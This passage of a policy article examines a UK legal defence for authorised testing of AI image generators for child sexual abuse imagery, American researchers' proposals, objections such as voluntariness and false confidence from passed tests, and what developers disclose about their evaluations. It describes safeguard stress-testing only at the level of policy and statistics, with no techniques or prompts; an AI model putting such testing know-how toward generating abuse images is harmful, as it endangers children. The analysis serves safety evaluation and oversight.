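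The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, require testers to pay for the scheme, and allow ministers to suspend or withdraw permission. The defence can cover making, sharing and possessing abuse images, so a tester could keep a result and show it to colleagues. It can also cover possessing an image-generator designed to make such images. The act creates a new offence for these tools, with a maximum sentence of five years, but the offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) presents the offence as aimed at offenders who adapt models for abuse rather than at AI developers in general.

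A few public bodies already have some protection. The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) gave Ofcom a defence to offences involving indecent photographs of children. The new image-generator offence has defences for Ofcom, the intelligence services and anyone who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company relying on the last defence might not learn whether it applied until after prosecutors had charged it.

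Authorised testing could show whether a particular finished model can produce CSAM, which no stand-in can do. It might not show how the model acquired the ability, because that would require training otherwise identical models with and without the abuse images. The act covers activities "in connection with" testing what a technology can make, but it is unclear whether ministers would extend this to training a new model on CSAM.

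### What American researchers are asking for

Kale and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar route that would let vetted institutions test models for this ability securely and within set limits. They leave the exact policy to later work, so the proposal gives no legal protection to anyone who acts on it now.

They also advise developers to bring in outside evaluators before release and share what they know about how offenders misuse their platforms. This could improve tests with stand-ins, but American law also forbids outside evaluators to generate CSAM.

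British permission would have limited use for an American company. A British authorisation is a defence only to British offences, so staff in London might lawfully make a test image that their colleagues in California could not lawfully receive. The company could presumably share failure rates and other written findings with its American staff, which may be enough to improve a safeguard.

### Objections to authorised testing

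The British scheme is voluntary. One critic quoted in Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* wanted a "mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision". This is a strong objection, because a company that expects an embarrassing result has a good reason not to test. But a duty would be hard to apply to the hobbyists who produce many of the most dangerous models by adapting open ones.

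Testing also means making new abuse images, which might resemble a real child, and exposing staff to them. Testers can reduce this harm by stopping at the first illegal picture when they only need to know whether a safeguard fails, and by using software to screen the other pictures. Measuring the failure rate precisely would require many more pictures, so regulators should ask for that precision only when a decision depends on it.

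The Home Office acknowledges that a tester could seriously breach the safety conditions, and the regulations may make this a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament would approve the general rules but would not vote on individual authorisations, which the Home Office considers essentially contractual or regulatory. If companies test their own models, the public will also need assurance that they report bad results.

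Finally, a passed test could create false confidence. If a tester makes n independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A thousand attempts without a success would therefore still allow a rate of one in 333, which is far too high for a public service. At five seconds per picture, meeting the 20-year standard that Creţu's team gives as an example would take about 126 million attempts without a success. A thousand machines could make that many pictures in about a week, but software would have to check nearly all of them, and its errors would limit what the test could prove.

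Even this calculation covers only the kinds of request that the tester tried. Creţu and colleagues explain that nobody can test every request and every way of altering a model. They think a low number of attempts is enough to show that a defence is inadequate, but that a high number may not show that it is adequate. For an open-weight model, a clean result also applies only to the version tested, which someone may later train further.

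These are good reasons not to treat authorised testing as proof that a model is safe, but weaker reasons to oppose it, because a test can find failures quickly and finding them is valuable in itself.

### What developers publish about their tests

Outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run, and even a fairly detailed document can omit the relevant result. For example, OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 left out the result of its evaluations involving minors.

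A company may have safeguards that it hasn't documented. It may keep the details secret so that offenders can't use them, or its lawyers may worry that describing its tests would look like admitting that it had generated illegal images. A published promise to filter training data, however, is not evidence that the filter works.

Kale and colleagues want governments to require developers to disclose whether they filtered their training data for CSAM. That would be a modest start, and it needn't reveal anything useful to an offender. A more informative disclosure would also cover what the developer tested, which stand-ins it used, how many attempts it made and how often the safeguard failed, but it could leave out the requests themselves.
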